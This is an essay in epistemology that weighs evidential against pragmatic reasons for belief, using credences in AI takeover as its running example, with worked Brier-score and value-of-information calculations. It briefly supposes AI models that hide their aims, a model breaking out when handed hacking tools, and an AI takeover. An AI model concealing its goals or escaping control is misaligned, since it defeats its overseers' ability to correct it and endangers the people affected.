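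The shipowner is a poor test of whether only evidence can justify a belief, because his belief was terrible for the passengers and a pragmatist who counted everyone's interests would condemn it too. A better test would be a poorly supported belief that helped people and harmed nobody. Clifford doubts that any exist, because he thinks every poorly supported belief makes the believer more credulous, but he gives no evidence for this psychological claim. It is plausible for someone whose job is to judge AI risk, but less so for a patient who tells herself once, before an operation, that she will be fine. William James also thought Clifford's rule too strict, because some choices cannot wait for evidence.

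### Scoring a credence

There is another argument for accuracy that doesn't depend on harm. It begins with the Brier score, which penalises squared error. Suppose Ruth's credence in a takeover is p and she reports q. By her own lights there is a chance p that she will pay a penalty of (1−q)², and a chance 1−p that she will pay q². Her expected penalty is therefore

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (p−q)²

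The first term on the right depends only on her credence. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. If her credence is 8%, she expects a penalty of 0.0736 if she reports 8%, 0.0772 if she reports 2% to sound calm, and 0.25 if she reports 50% to get attention.

Some penalties that look sensible don't work this way. If examiners penalized her by the difference between her report and the outcome, without squaring it, her expected penalty would be about 0.147 for reporting 8% and only 0.08 for reporting zero. She would do best to say that takeover was impossible, even though she didn't believe it.

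The discussion so far is about what Ruth should say. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce applied a similar idea to what people should believe. There was already a well-known argument that credences should obey the laws of probability, because someone whose credences break them would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Joyce objected that this reason is practical, and wanted one based only on how accurately credences represent the world.

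His kind of argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose someone gives takeover 10% and no takeover 80%, which add up to only 90%. If a takeover happens, the two Brier penalties add up to 1.45, and if it doesn't, they add up to 0.05. If the person had given 15% and 85%, the totals would have been 1.445 and 0.045. The second pair is more accurate whatever happens, so it makes no sense to hold the first. For any credences that break the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is certain to be more accurate.

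Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, uses this method to support several more rules. One is *conditionalization*, which concerns new evidence. If Ruth thinks a takeover would be 20% likely given that models routinely hide their aims, she should plan to move to 20% if she learns only that they do. With more hesitation, Pettigrew also defends the rule that someone with no evidence should treat every possibility as equally likely. This follows if the person is extremely cautious and wants to minimize the worst possible penalty. For a yes-or-no question, a credence of 50% brings a penalty of 0.25 either way, while a credence of 8% risks a penalty of about 0.85. This rule doesn't justify setting p(doom) at 50%, because there is some evidence about takeover and because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who counts extinction under AI,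 comfortable subjection to AI and no takeover as three equal possibilities will get 67% for takeover.

Scores can also show when a credence is high enough for plain belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), a true belief scores R, a false belief scores −W, and suspending judgment scores zero. Believing has a better expected score than suspending judgment when one's credence is above W/(R+W). Ruth is 92% confident that there will be no takeover. If she thinks a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 90% and she should believe there won't be one. If she thinks it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95% and she should suspend judgment. So two people with the same credence can honestly give different answers when asked whether they believe a takeover is coming.

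All this is known as *accuracy-first epistemology*, and it leaves two large questions open. It requires Ruth's credences to fit together, but credences of 0.08%, 8% and 80% can all do that, so she still needs evidence to choose between them. It also doesn't establish how much accuracy matters compared with anything else. Pettigrew writes only about "purely epistemic" value. According to *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*, the philosopher Pritchard warns against confusing this with the practical value of having true beliefs. Owen's evidence supported 10%, but he slept better at 2%. An accuracy-first philosopher can tell him that the lower credence adds 0.0064 to his expected penalty, but not whether better sleep justifies the increase.

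### What a better estimate changes

People also use credences to make decisions, so accuracy has a practical value that Owen should care about. The economist Robin Hanson gives the usual explanation in *Why is Truth Good?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Which action is best depends on how the world is, so information that rules out some possibilities helps a person choose.

Suppose a takeover would cause a loss of 100 units, and a government is considering a safety programme that costs 1 unit and would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth. If the risk is r, the programme prevents an expected loss of 100 × r/5, or 20r, so it is worth the money when r is above 5%.

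Now suppose the government's advisers think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%. Their overall credence is 12.55%, which gives the programme an expected net benefit of 1.51, so they recommend it. If they could first find out which figure was right, they would recommend it only at 25%, where the net benefit is 4. There is a 50% chance of that, so the expected net benefit would be 2. The information is therefore worth 0.49, nearly half the cost of the programme, because it might save the government from paying for a programme it doesn't need.

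Advisers can also learn of a need they would have missed. If they thought the risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 6%, their average would be 3.05% and they would reject the programme. Learning the answer would be worth 0.1, because the programme is worth having if the risk is 6%. But if they were sure the risk was either 25% or 70%, they would recommend the programme in both cases, so learning which was right would be worth nothing for this choice.

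Real studies are rarely so conclusive. In the first case, where 0.1% and 25% are equally likely, suppose a study would identify the right figure nine times in ten. If it pointed to 0.1%, the advisers' estimate would fall to about 2.6% and they would drop the programme, which makes the study worth about 0.24. If the study were right only four times in five, the same result would more than halve their estimate, to 5.08%, but they would still recommend the programme, so the study would be worth nothing to them.

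This makes the cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study look less useful for some purposes. The sceptic in the institute's example would move from 1% to either 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on the answer. Both figures are below 5%, so she would still reject this programme. But a move to 3.37% could change her mind about an equally effective programme that cost 0.4, because the threshold for that one is 2%.

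The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about such cases in 1967. If evidence is free, a person's expected result from looking at it before choosing is at least as good as their expected result from choosing straight away. It is better if some possible finding would make a different choice better than the one they would otherwise make. Write EU(a | e) for the expected value of action a after finding e, and P(e) for the probability of that finding. Then

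Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the expected result when the person picks the best action for each finding, and the right side is the expected result when they pick one action for all findings. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the evidence can still do what they would have done without it. This holds on average, but evidence can still mislead in a particular case. If the true risk were 25% and the study wrongly pointed to 0.1%, the government would lose a net benefit of 4.

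The theorem has conditions, and some of them are hard to meet for AI takeover. The evidence must be free, and it isn't if the advisers have to wait for it while laboratories keep building. The person must plan to update by conditionalization and then choose whatever has the highest expected value. Someone who has resolved to keep a comforting belief whatever he reads can't expect the same benefit. Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation as it was. A test that gives a model real hacking tools to see whether it breaks out changes the situation, and so does a study that discourages the people who could have prevented a disaster. There is also a dispute about whether the theorem holds for people who can be wrong about what their evidence is. On some theories of evidence, such a person can set up an inquiry that is bound to raise their credence in a claim, and may do better to ignore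 the free evidence.

A practical person might accept the theorem and still say that the argument about numbers has gone on long enough. If someone thinks the risk is at least 25%, it is already high enough to act on, and refining it further is pointless. This is right about the programme, but it isn't the only choice. Suppose the government could instead impose a moratorium on training more capable models, which would cost 13 and cut the risk by half. These are the expected net benefits:

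| Risk of takeover | Do nothing | Programme | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −0.98 | −12.95 |
| 25% | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 13 | 22 |

The moratorium is better than the programme when the risk is above 40%. If the advisers think 25% and 70% are equally likely, they will recommend the moratorium, which has an expected net benefit of 10.75. If they could find out which figure was right before choosing, the expected net benefit would be 13. The information is therefore worth 2.25, more than twice the cost of the programme, although it was worth nothing for the first choice. People who agree that the risk is "high enough to act on" may still need to know how high it is to agree on how drastic the action should be.

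People who fund work on takeover risk sometimes need to know where the risk comes from more than how large it is. Suppose Ruth, a funder, thinks there is a 40% chance that capable systems would try to take over and a 25% chance that an attempt would succeed. A colleague could reach the same total of 10% with estimates of 10% and 100%. Ruth has good reason to pay for better ways of stopping an attempt, since she thinks most attempts would already fail and better methods could make more of them fail. Her colleague thinks every attempt would succeed, so unless the new methods would change that, the money should go towards preventing attempts. A better estimate of the total wouldn't settle their disagreement about what to fund.

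Averaging over many thresholds also connects decisions with the Brier score. Suppose Ruth faces a series of choices about whether to pay an amount t to avoid a loss of 1, and t is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She should pay whenever the risk is above t. If the evidence supports p and she acts on q, she makes a mistake only when t falls between the two, and each mistake costs her the gap between p and t. On average this comes to (p−q)²/2, half of the extra Brier penalty. The thresholds for real choices about AI are not spread so evenly. If most proposals are cheap, more of them will have thresholds between 1% and 10% than between 60% and 70%, and an error of a few percentage points will matter more at the low end.

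### Choosing a false belief

Suppose Owen sits on the board that will decide on the programme. At the 10% risk his evidence supports, the programme would prevent an expected loss of 2 and cost 1. At the 2% he would like to believe, it would prevent an expected loss of only 0.4, so he would vote against it and give up an expected net benefit of 1. Sleeping better might be worth that much to him, but he has to use the 10% to work this out.

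Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, makes a general argument of this kind in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. His example is a driver who overrates his own skill, so he is happy and unworried but doesn't wear a seat belt. Whether he is better off this way depends on how likely he is to crash. He can't judge that without knowing how well he really drives, so if he never finds out, he is choosing his bias blindly. To regain his happy belief after finding out, he would have to forget what he learned, and then forget that he had forgotten it. Yudkowsky also doubts that people can decide to believe something they think is false, though they might come to believe that they believe it.

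The psychological part of this is too strong. Clifford's shipowner came to believe what suited him without any single act of will, and Owen could do the same by reading only optimists. In a forum debate, *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict*, one participant imagines a powerful being that will destroy everything you value unless you stop believing in red pandas. Another says they might have a 5% chance of succeeding, and suggests starting with the thought that the animals look too cute to be real and the videos look animatronic. Beliefs about takeover should be much easier to change, because nobody can check them by direct observation, as they could check that red pandas exist by going to a zoo.

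Yudkowsky's other point is better, but it applies only when a decision depends on the answer. Suppose Owen, a retired music teacher with no say over any AI programme, would vote, save and spend his time the same way whether he put the risk at 2% or 10%. He can then know that believing the lower figure won't make any of his decisions worse, even if he doesn't know the true risk. The government was in the same position when it knew that the programme was worthwhile at both 25% and 70%. But Owen has to be right that no relevant choice will come up, and this may be hard to predict over twenty years.

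Hanson thinks many people are in roughly this position. In *What Use Far Truth?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he discusses "far" beliefs, such as those about religion, politics or cosmology. He argues that these beliefs affect a person's life through their behaviour and what their associates think of them, neither of which depends much on whether the beliefs are true. He notes that religious people tend to be happier, live longer and commit less crime. He grants that this is partly because good people become religious, but thinks religion probably improves people as well. He finds religious claims implausible himself, and asks readers who agree why they don't try to believe them anyway. His earlier chapter, *Enhancing our truth orientation* (2009), compares beliefs to clothes. People dress for protection in harsh weather and for appearance in mild weather. Similarly, they want accurate beliefs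 when the stakes are high and flattering ones when a belief has few personal consequences.

For most people, takeover is a far topic in this sense. They can do almost nothing about it, but they will notice at once if their friends think their opinion is ridiculous. But this gives Owen no particular reason to prefer 2%. If his friends all work in AI safety, a high p(doom) may make him more welcome, and if they work in sales at an AI company, a low one may. Hanson's evidence about religion is also a doubtful guide here. Religious people get a congregation and a good deal of practical advice along with their beliefs, while someone who decides that takeover is unlikely gets no congregation. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit of religion comes from the beliefs themselves.

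Hanson makes exceptions, and they cover many of the people whose opinions on takeover matter most. He thinks truth is worth more to people with unusual influence over a far topic, which would include the heads of AI companies and the legislators who regulate them. In a second post, *Far Truth Is For Extremes*, he adds people who could become respected experts in a community that judges claims by reasonably reliable tests, and people who would act on an unpopular truth with large consequences for themselves, such as by paying for cryonics (having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival). Econlib reports a talk in which Hanson advised people who want to change the world to work on their own biases before attaching themselves to a cause, because others usually disagree with them and are usually more right than the would-be reformers think.

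Hanson's advice to everyone else is about their own lives, and it works badly if they all take it. One voter's opinion of takeover risk has almost no effect on policy, but together voters may decide whether a government restricts AI. If each believes whatever is socially comfortable, the government will respond to fashion. Clifford's claim that beliefs are common property, which seemed exaggerated for the patient awaiting her operation, is much more convincing here.

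Some people also want to know the truth for its own sake. Hanson suspects that they mainly want to think they like truth, since evolution is more likely to have produced that desire. But the origin of a desire doesn't show that it is fake. A participant in the forum debate replies that evolution probably gave people a taste for chocolate because it is full of calories, yet nobody concludes that people only think they like the taste.

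A false belief may also influence decisions its owner never meant it to. A reader of Hanson's second post worries that the habit of self-deception would spread from far topics to near ones, whereas Hanson thinks most religious people keep the two apart without much effort. In an example from the forum debate, the belief does spread. Someone has persuaded himself that he is certain to succeed at a task, when his real chance is 75%. A stranger then offers him a bet in which he wins $100 if he succeeds and loses $10,000 if he fails. He accepts because he thinks he can't lose, but his expected loss is $2,425. Similarly, Owen's 2% might help him sleep for years, but if he later took a job guarding a dangerous model, it might make him less careful than he should be.

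A person may need willpower more than accuracy. One commenter on the LessWrong post *a dialogue on doublethink* says that many people he has met reason better than he does but lack willpower or stamina. If Owen is like them, a more accurate p(doom) won't get him out of bed. Believing a false one is a possible remedy, but he would have to compare it with others that leave his judgment intact, such as working with a friend or reading less news.

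Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the person who chooses the false belief is the one who will hold it. On the podcast, Hanson's co-host Agnes Callard offers him a pill that would make him believe some falsehoods but satisfy his desires better overall. Hanson says that if he were completely convinced of this, he would have to want the pill. The example works because someone else knows what he wants and what the pill would do. In the case of AI takeover, that someone might be a government that believed the risk was 10% but told its citizens it was 1% to keep them calm. The citizens would then reject a programme they would have supported at 10%. The government can't check its own figure either, so it might be calming them about a much greater danger than it supposed.

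## Whether a belief's benefits are reasons to hold it

Hanson would want a pill that gave him useful falsehoods, if he were sure it worked. A pragmatist about reasons makes the stronger claim that a belief's usefulness can be a reason for the belief itself, just as evidence can. The most famous argument of this kind is Pascal's wager, which is about belief in God, and critics often object that the case for concern about AI takeover has the same form.

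The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he treated the question as a bet. *Infinity in Pascal’s Wager* sets out the standard version, in which p is a person's credence that God exists and A, B and C are finite amounts of value:

| | God exists (chance p) | God does not exist (chance 1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | A |
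| Don't bet on God | B | C |

In Pascal's wager, betting on God has an expected value of p × ∞ + (1−p) × A, where p is the probability that God exists and A is a finite payoff. This is infinite as long as p is above zero. Not betting has an expected value of pB + (1−p)C, which is finite because B and C are finite. On this argument, a person should bet on God even if p is one in a trillion. Pascal didn't think people could believe at will, so he advised the unbeliever to take holy water and have masses said until belief came.

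The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called the wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". The wager has serious problems, though, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* discusses two of them. The first is that the same calculation supports betting on any god who promises an infinite reward, and a person can't worship them all. The second is that decision theory gives absurd results when values are infinite. For example, tossing a coin and betting on God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expected value, because half of infinity is still infinite, so the calculation can't show that betting on God is better than tossing the coin.

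The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes arguments in which a belief benefits the believer only if it is true, as with Pascal's infinite reward in heaven, from those in which it benefits the believer either way. Owen's reason for wanting to put the chance of takeover at 2% instead of 10% is of the second kind and doesn't depend on an infinite reward. He will sleep better at 2% whether or not a takeover is coming.

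### James's conditions

The American philosopher William James disliked the tone of Pascal's wager, and joked that God might enjoy refusing to reward people who believed on such a calculation. But he agreed that people sometimes have to choose before the evidence is in. *The Will to Believe* (1896) argues that hopes and fears may decide between two hypotheses if the choice is living, forced and momentous, and evidence can't decide it.

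A choice is *living* if both hypotheses seem like real possibilities to the person choosing. James expected his audience to feel this about being an agnostic or a Christian, but not about being a theosophist or a Muslim. A choice is *forced* if there is no way to avoid it. The choice between accepting a given truth and going without it is forced, but the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not, because a person can stay at home. A choice is *momentous* if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high or the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join a North Pole expedition. A chemist's decision to spend a year on a hypothesis is not momentous, because if the hypothesis comes to nothing, the chemist has only lost some time.

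James also thinks Clifford, who forbade belief on insufficient evidence, cared too much about avoiding errors. People want to believe truths too, and someone who believes nothing will avoid every error but miss every truth. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

As before, a true plain belief scores R and a false one scores −W. At a credence of 50%, believing either side has an expected score of (R−W)/2, so a person who values truth more than she fears error, with R above W, does better by believing either side than by suspending judgment, which scores 0. This supports James when the evidence is evenly balanced, but Ruth's credence in a takeover is 8%. Believing in one would beat suspending judgment only if R were more than 11.5 times W. Even then, believing that there won't be a takeover would score far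 higher, so a willingness to risk error can't justify believing the less likely side.

### Testing the conditions on takeover

Ruth treats both takeover and its absence as living hypotheses, but takeover is a dead hypothesis for someone who thinks AI will never do more than predict words. James warns that people's wishes often decide which hypotheses seem dead to them, because they tend to disbelieve whatever they have no use for. An engineer whose salary depends on an AI product may be unable to take the danger seriously, and a campaigner may be unable to consider that AI might be safe.

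Whether the choice is momentous depends on who is choosing. A government that hands its weapons to AI systems may be unable to take them back, so its decision is momentous. Ruth can revise her credence later without losing anything, so her opinion may not be momentous even though a takeover would matter enormously.

The evidence about takeover is inconclusive. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, that is enough for James, even if further evidence could settle the matter. But he is defending belief where the evidence favors neither side, and Ruth thinks it makes a takeover much less likely than not.

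Owen could reply that the evidence only narrows his credence to a range. If every credence from 1% to 50% seems defensible, perhaps he may choose 2% because it suits him. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, attributes a similar view to Robert Nozick, who thought that beliefs always need adequate evidence, but that expected benefits can settle which to hold when several fit the same evidence. This is the most reasonable version of Owen's proposal, since he wouldn't believe anything the evidence excludes. But at 2% he would vote against the safety programme, even though most of the range is above 5%, where the programme is worth its cost. He would do better to consider the whole range when he votes.

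The choice also doesn't seem to be forced, which is the weakest point in applying James to takeover. James says waiting for evidence is itself a choice. His example is a man who never proposes to a woman because he isn't sure she will turn out to be an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. In a note, he adds that "belief is measured by action", so anyone who forbids a belief also forbids acting on it. He assumes that the person who waits will meanwhile act much as an unbeliever would.

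That assumption does not hold for anyone who can act on a credence, as Ruth does when she supports the safety programme with a credence of 8%. James allows only two options, accepting a truth or going without it, but a person's credence can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether plain belief serves any purpose once people have credences. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, lists some answers, including that it serves none and that it makes decisions simpler. His own view is that it helps people coordinate, because it tracks what a person would accept as a reason. A safety committee might need this, since its members can't easily plan together if each assigns a slightly different probability to takeover. But they could all accept "there is a substantial chance of takeover" as a reason for precautions without having to agree on whether takeover will happen, and the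 evidence may well support that claim.

Some choices are forced. A company either releases a model on Monday or it doesn't, and delaying has its own drawbacks. James is right that nobody escapes such a decision by calling themselves undecided. To decide well, the company needs a credence and some idea of the drawbacks of each option, but it can have both without believing either side.

### Arguments for counting only evidence

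James himself says that nobody can believe, just by trying, that Abraham Lincoln is a myth or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. Evidentialists used to argue from this that only evidence can be a reason for belief, because a person can't have a reason to do the impossible, and people can believe only what they take the evidence to support.

Reisner replies in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* that this depends on what "can" means. If it means "can by an act of will", people can't believe well-supported claims that way either, so nobody has a reason to believe anything. If it means whatever a person's psychology allows at the moment, someone who stubbornly ignores evidence has no reason to stop. If it includes hypnosis or a knock on the head, people can believe almost anything, so the argument no longer excludes useful beliefs. According to Reisner, philosophers have largely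 abandoned the argument.

A newer argument starts from how people decide what to believe. When Ruth asks herself whether to believe that a takeover is coming, she ends up asking whether one is coming. Nishi Shah, quoted on the philosophy blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005), holds that nobody can settle whether to believe something unless they think they have settled whether it is true. If so, a belief's benefits can never persuade someone who is thinking through whether to hold it.

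Reisner answers that people do sometimes reason from a belief's benefits. Someone on their deathbed may think that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate and conclude that they will be reincarnated. Evidentialists will call this bad reasoning, but if their only objection is that it ignores the evidence, they are assuming what they set out to prove. Miriam McCormick, whose work Reisner describes, adds that people can shape their beliefs indirectly, as Pascal's unbeliever does by going to mass. She sees no principled explanation of why direct reasoning alone should determine what counts as a reason to believe.

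These replies are fair, but Shah's point still applies to Owen, who would find it hard to keep thinking "the risk is 2%" while also thinking "I believe this only because it helps me sleep". So even if benefits can justify a belief, people may need to hide that justification from themselves to keep the belief.

Suppose an AI company offers Ruth $10,000 to believe that takeover is impossible. The offer isn't evidence that takeover is impossible, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for believing it. Evidentialists say the money gives her a reason to want the belief, or to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on pragmatic arguments describes a more extreme case, in which aliens kidnap Clifford and will destroy humanity unless he believes something he has no good evidence for. They give him pills that produce the belief for a day. Clifford should obviously swallow them, and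 an evidentialist can agree, because swallowing a pill is an action. In such cases, evidentialists and their opponents seem to give the same advice and disagree only about how to describe it.

Reisner designed a case to separate reasons to hold a belief from reasons to cause or want it. A demon will do something terrible unless you believe a certain falsehood without having done anything to cause the belief. You already believe it, and you neither caused nor wanted this. An evidentialist can't approve of your actions or desires and has to disapprove of the belief. Reisner finds it odd to say that nothing is right about a state of mind that saves the world. But an evidentialist could say that having this belief is very good, just as having a rare blood type that a hospital needs is good, and that you had no reason for either.

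Rinard thinks this makes belief a special case without good reason. *No Exception for Belief* (Rinard 2017) compares believing something to wearing a raincoat. If wearing one is rational when it maximizes expected value, then so is holding a belief. *Equal Treatment for Belief* gives the more general principle that people should answer "What should I believe?" in the same way as "What should I do?" This theory is simple and explains why Clifford should take the pill without separating the pill from the belief. But it also means that a large enough bribe is as good a reason to believe something as any evidence. An evidentialist can answer that a belief about the weather, unlike a raincoat, represents the weather. If someone is paid to believe it is sunny when it is raining, something is wrong with the belief, however large the payment.

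Reisner takes a more moderate view than Rinard. He thinks there are both evidential and practical reasons for belief, and *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* lists the philosopher Leary among those who share this view. One of Reisner's arguments uses a game in which a machine, whose rules you know, reads your mind and displays a number that depends on the one you expect. If you expect a positive number n, it shows n/2 + 1, so if you expect 28, it shows 15. If you expect zero or a negative number, it shows n/2 − 1. If you expect no particular number, it shows 16.

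The only specific numbers you can expect without proving yourself wrong are 2 and −2, and you have no evidence for either until you expect it. You also can't suspend judgment, because you know that the machine would then show 16, and as soon as you expected 16 it would show 9. Reisner concludes that it must be permissible to believe one of the two without prior evidence. If someone offers a prize for expecting −2, there seems to be no good objection to taking it. This is a convincing case of benefits breaking a tie, but takeover risk is different, because believing that the risk is 2% doesn't make it 2%.

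### Whether weighing the arguments takes sides

*Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* also objects to the way philosophers conduct this dispute. They collect arguments for and against each view, which is what an evidentialist would recommend. A pragmatist should also ask which view it pays to believe, and the paper argues that it pays to be a pragmatist. When the evidence and the benefits favour the same belief, pragmatists and evidentialists both hold it. When they favour different beliefs, the pragmatist holds the more useful one. Suppose this happens n times in a life. The total advantage of being a pragmatist is then

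P = Σ (value of the most useful belief − value of the best-supported belief)

Every term in the sum is positive. The paper suggests that the balance would favour evidentialism only in very unlikely circumstances, such as if a billionaire paid philosophers to be evidentialists.

The formula assumes that pragmatists hold the beliefs that are most useful. Real pragmatists could easily misjudge which beliefs those are, as Owen would if his comforting 2% estimate later made him careless in guarding a dangerous model. If such mistakes were common or harmful enough, people who followed the evidence would do better, even by a pragmatist's standards. The paper mentions in a note that people might do worse by trying to follow pragmatism, but says it can't examine the possibility there, although its practical case depends on people not doing worse.

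The complaint about method is partly right. As the paper points out, if evidence favours evidentialism and benefits favour pragmatism, neither side has a reason by its own standards to change its mind. But anyone who wants to know which view is true needs evidence, and pragmatists, including the paper's author, still offer it.

The paper's suggested formula for people undecided between evidentialism and pragmatism is to multiply their credence in evidentialism by how strongly the evidence favours it, multiply their credence in pragmatism by how much more useful it is to believe, and compare the results. Suppose Ruth gives evidentialism 70% and pragmatism 30%, and the evidence favours evidentialism by a ratio of 1.2. Evidentialism then scores 0.7 × 1.2, or 0.84. If believing pragmatism is worth 3 units to her and believing evidentialism is worth 1, pragmatism scores higher, at 0.3 × 3, or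 0.9. Adding 10 units to both values doesn't change her preferences, but it changes the ratio to 13 to 11, so pragmatism scores only about 0.35 and evidentialism is now higher. According to a note in the paper, the values must first be put on a suitable scale, but there is no explanation of how to do this, and the result depends on it.

### A parent and a researcher

Nadia has two small children. As far as she can judge, the evidence supports an 8% chance of AI takeover, and the thought spoils her evenings with her children. She would be a happier person and a better mother if she believed the risk was negligible, say one in 10,000.

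An evidentialist will tell Nadia that this is no reason to believe it. But she has excellent reasons to read less about AI, talk to a therapist or make plans for the summer. She can also believe that there probably won't be a takeover, since she considers that 92% likely, and she can hope that there won't be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Stuart Mill thought hope was permissible if the thing hoped for might be true for all one knows and hoping for it contributes to someone's happiness. Nadia's hope easily meets both conditions. She may find that she can get most of the comfort she wanted without changing her estimate.

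James's argument supports her less than one might expect. If only complete confidence would bring her peace, her choice is forced as far as that peace is concerned, because she can't have it while keeping her doubts. But his argument applies only to questions that the evidence leaves open, and she thinks the evidence favours 8% over one in 10,000.

A pragmatist like Rinard would compare the consequences of each belief. Suppose fear will make Nadia's family lose 10 units of happiness over the years. Suppose also that if she thought the risk was negligible, there would be a 5% chance that she would ignore a real warning, with a loss of 100 units. The expected loss from the comforting belief is then 5 units, less than the 10 from fear, so she should hold it if she can. If the chance were 15%, the expected loss would be 15 units and she should not.

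Tomas, a researcher, has invented a method for keeping AI systems under control. The evidence supports a 30% chance that it will work, but he would work longer hours if he thought the chance was 70%. An evidentialist will say that the extra hours are no reason to believe the higher number. He can still believe that he will keep working hard. Ziska argues that people's beliefs about their own future actions typically come from their intentions and don't need to rest on evidence, a view that is neither evidentialist nor pragmatist. Reisner describes a related case from Berislav Marušić about couples who promise to stay together for life though they know the divorce rate. If they can promise sincerely, they seem to need to believe that they will succeed. Similarly, Tomas could promise to stay in his job for five years, and believe that he will, even if most of his colleagues have left sooner.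 But whether his method works isn't up to him in the same way, so his determination can't justify believing that it will.

Pragmatists can make a better case for Tomas's belief than for Nadia's, because many people would benefit from his extra work. But they also have to count the belief's other effects. Suppose his company asks him whether the method is good enough to let a model act without human approval. Requiring approval means a loss of 40 units, and a failure without it would mean a loss of 100. If Tomas believes there is a 70% chance that the method works, he will expect a loss of only 30 from dropping approval, so he will recommend dropping it. The true chance is 30%, which makes the expected loss 70, or 30 more than if the company had kept requiring approval. For the belief to be useful overall, his longer hours would have to be worth more than those 30 units. James wanted researchers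 to care about their results, but he thought the best researchers balanced eagerness for one side with an equally "keen nervousness" about being deceived.

Evidentialists and pragmatists respond differently when a belief starts to affect other people. An evidentialist will say that the evidence supports the same credence as before, though relying on a careless belief may now be a worse wrong. A pragmatist may reach the opposite verdict from before. If Nadia is elected to parliament and has to vote on the safety programme, her comfortable belief could expose millions of people to a risk they would have paid to reduce. A pragmatist who counts their interests would tell her to give it up, but one who counts only hers might not. James defends a right to believe "at our own risk", but that right may not cover a legislator who believes what suits her, because she is mostly taking risks with other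 people's lives.

Sharing an estimate can also affect the people who hear it. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher James Beattie accused David Hume of robbing suffering people of their only comfort by attacking religion in public. Nadia could make the same accusation against whoever persuaded her that the risk was 8%. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction, Beattie's argument depends on the claim that it is wrong to make someone worse off without compensating them. Nadia may be compensated, since informed voters can demand precautions that make her children safer. Frightening people who can do nothing about the danger is harder to defend, but that is a reason to be tactful, not to tell them that the risk is zero.

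### Whether concern about takeover is a Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor warn about Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow. On this view, preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is. They add that even without counting future generations, a risk of just 1% to billions of lives seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

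Only the argument about unlimited losses resembles Pascal's. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, a finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can support the 1%. They may be right, but the estimate can be unreliable without the risk being small. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million should have a credence of about 5%.

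Pascal also wanted the unbeliever to end up convinced that God exists, and he recommended masses and holy water as the means. The argument for precautions against takeover doesn't require anyone to change their credence. Ruth can pay for the safety programme while putting the probability of takeover at 8%, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance while being nearly certain that the house won't burn down. Someone could argue, as Pascal did, that people should convince themselves takeover is coming, because they will be glad they did if it comes and will have lost little if it doesn't. But Ruth can get the benefit of being prepared without that conviction.

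An argument for acting can still go wrong in the way Pascal's did, if the probability is tiny enough. The safety programme costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of takeover by a fifth. The smaller the risk, the larger the loss has to be before the programme is worth its cost:

| Risk of takeover | Loss at which the programme breaks even |
|---|---|
| 8% | 62.5 |
| 1% | 500 |
| One in a million | 5 million |
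| One in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) | 5 sextillion |

In the bottom row, the case for the programme rests almost entirely on the size of the imagined loss. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the blog Thing of Things, explains why nobody should trust such an argument. People can reason fairly well about chances of one in 100, and with practice about one in 10,000, but not about one in a sextillion. At that scale they would also have to consider every other wild possibility, including that human extinction would be good because it would lead to the evolution of blissfully happy crabs. As with the competing gods in Pascal's wager, for every one-in-a-sextillion story in which a safety rule saves humanity, someone can invent another in which it dooms humanity. Speculative projects also tend to disappoint, because when people compare many rough estimates, the project that looks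 best usually does so partly because of an error in its favour.

None of this applies to a risk of 8%, or even 1%. The blog's author asked people working in AI safety how likely human extinction was within a decade, and they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the stakes made up for it. The author's own guess was about 1%. These figures could all be much too high. If so, the people who gave them misjudged the evidence rather than repeating Pascal's mistake.

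A reader who works in AI safety replied that the charge might be fairer if it were about careers, because the risk may be large but one person's chance of changing it is minute. Suppose 10,000 people together reduce the risk of takeover from 8% to 7%. On average, each of them has reduced it by one in a million. That is small, but people wear seat belts on drives where the belt is even less likely to save their life. One in a million is also a thousand trillion times larger than one in a sextillion. So a career in AI safety isn't Pascalian if the whole group has a reasonable chance of making a difference, though it may be if the group doesn't.

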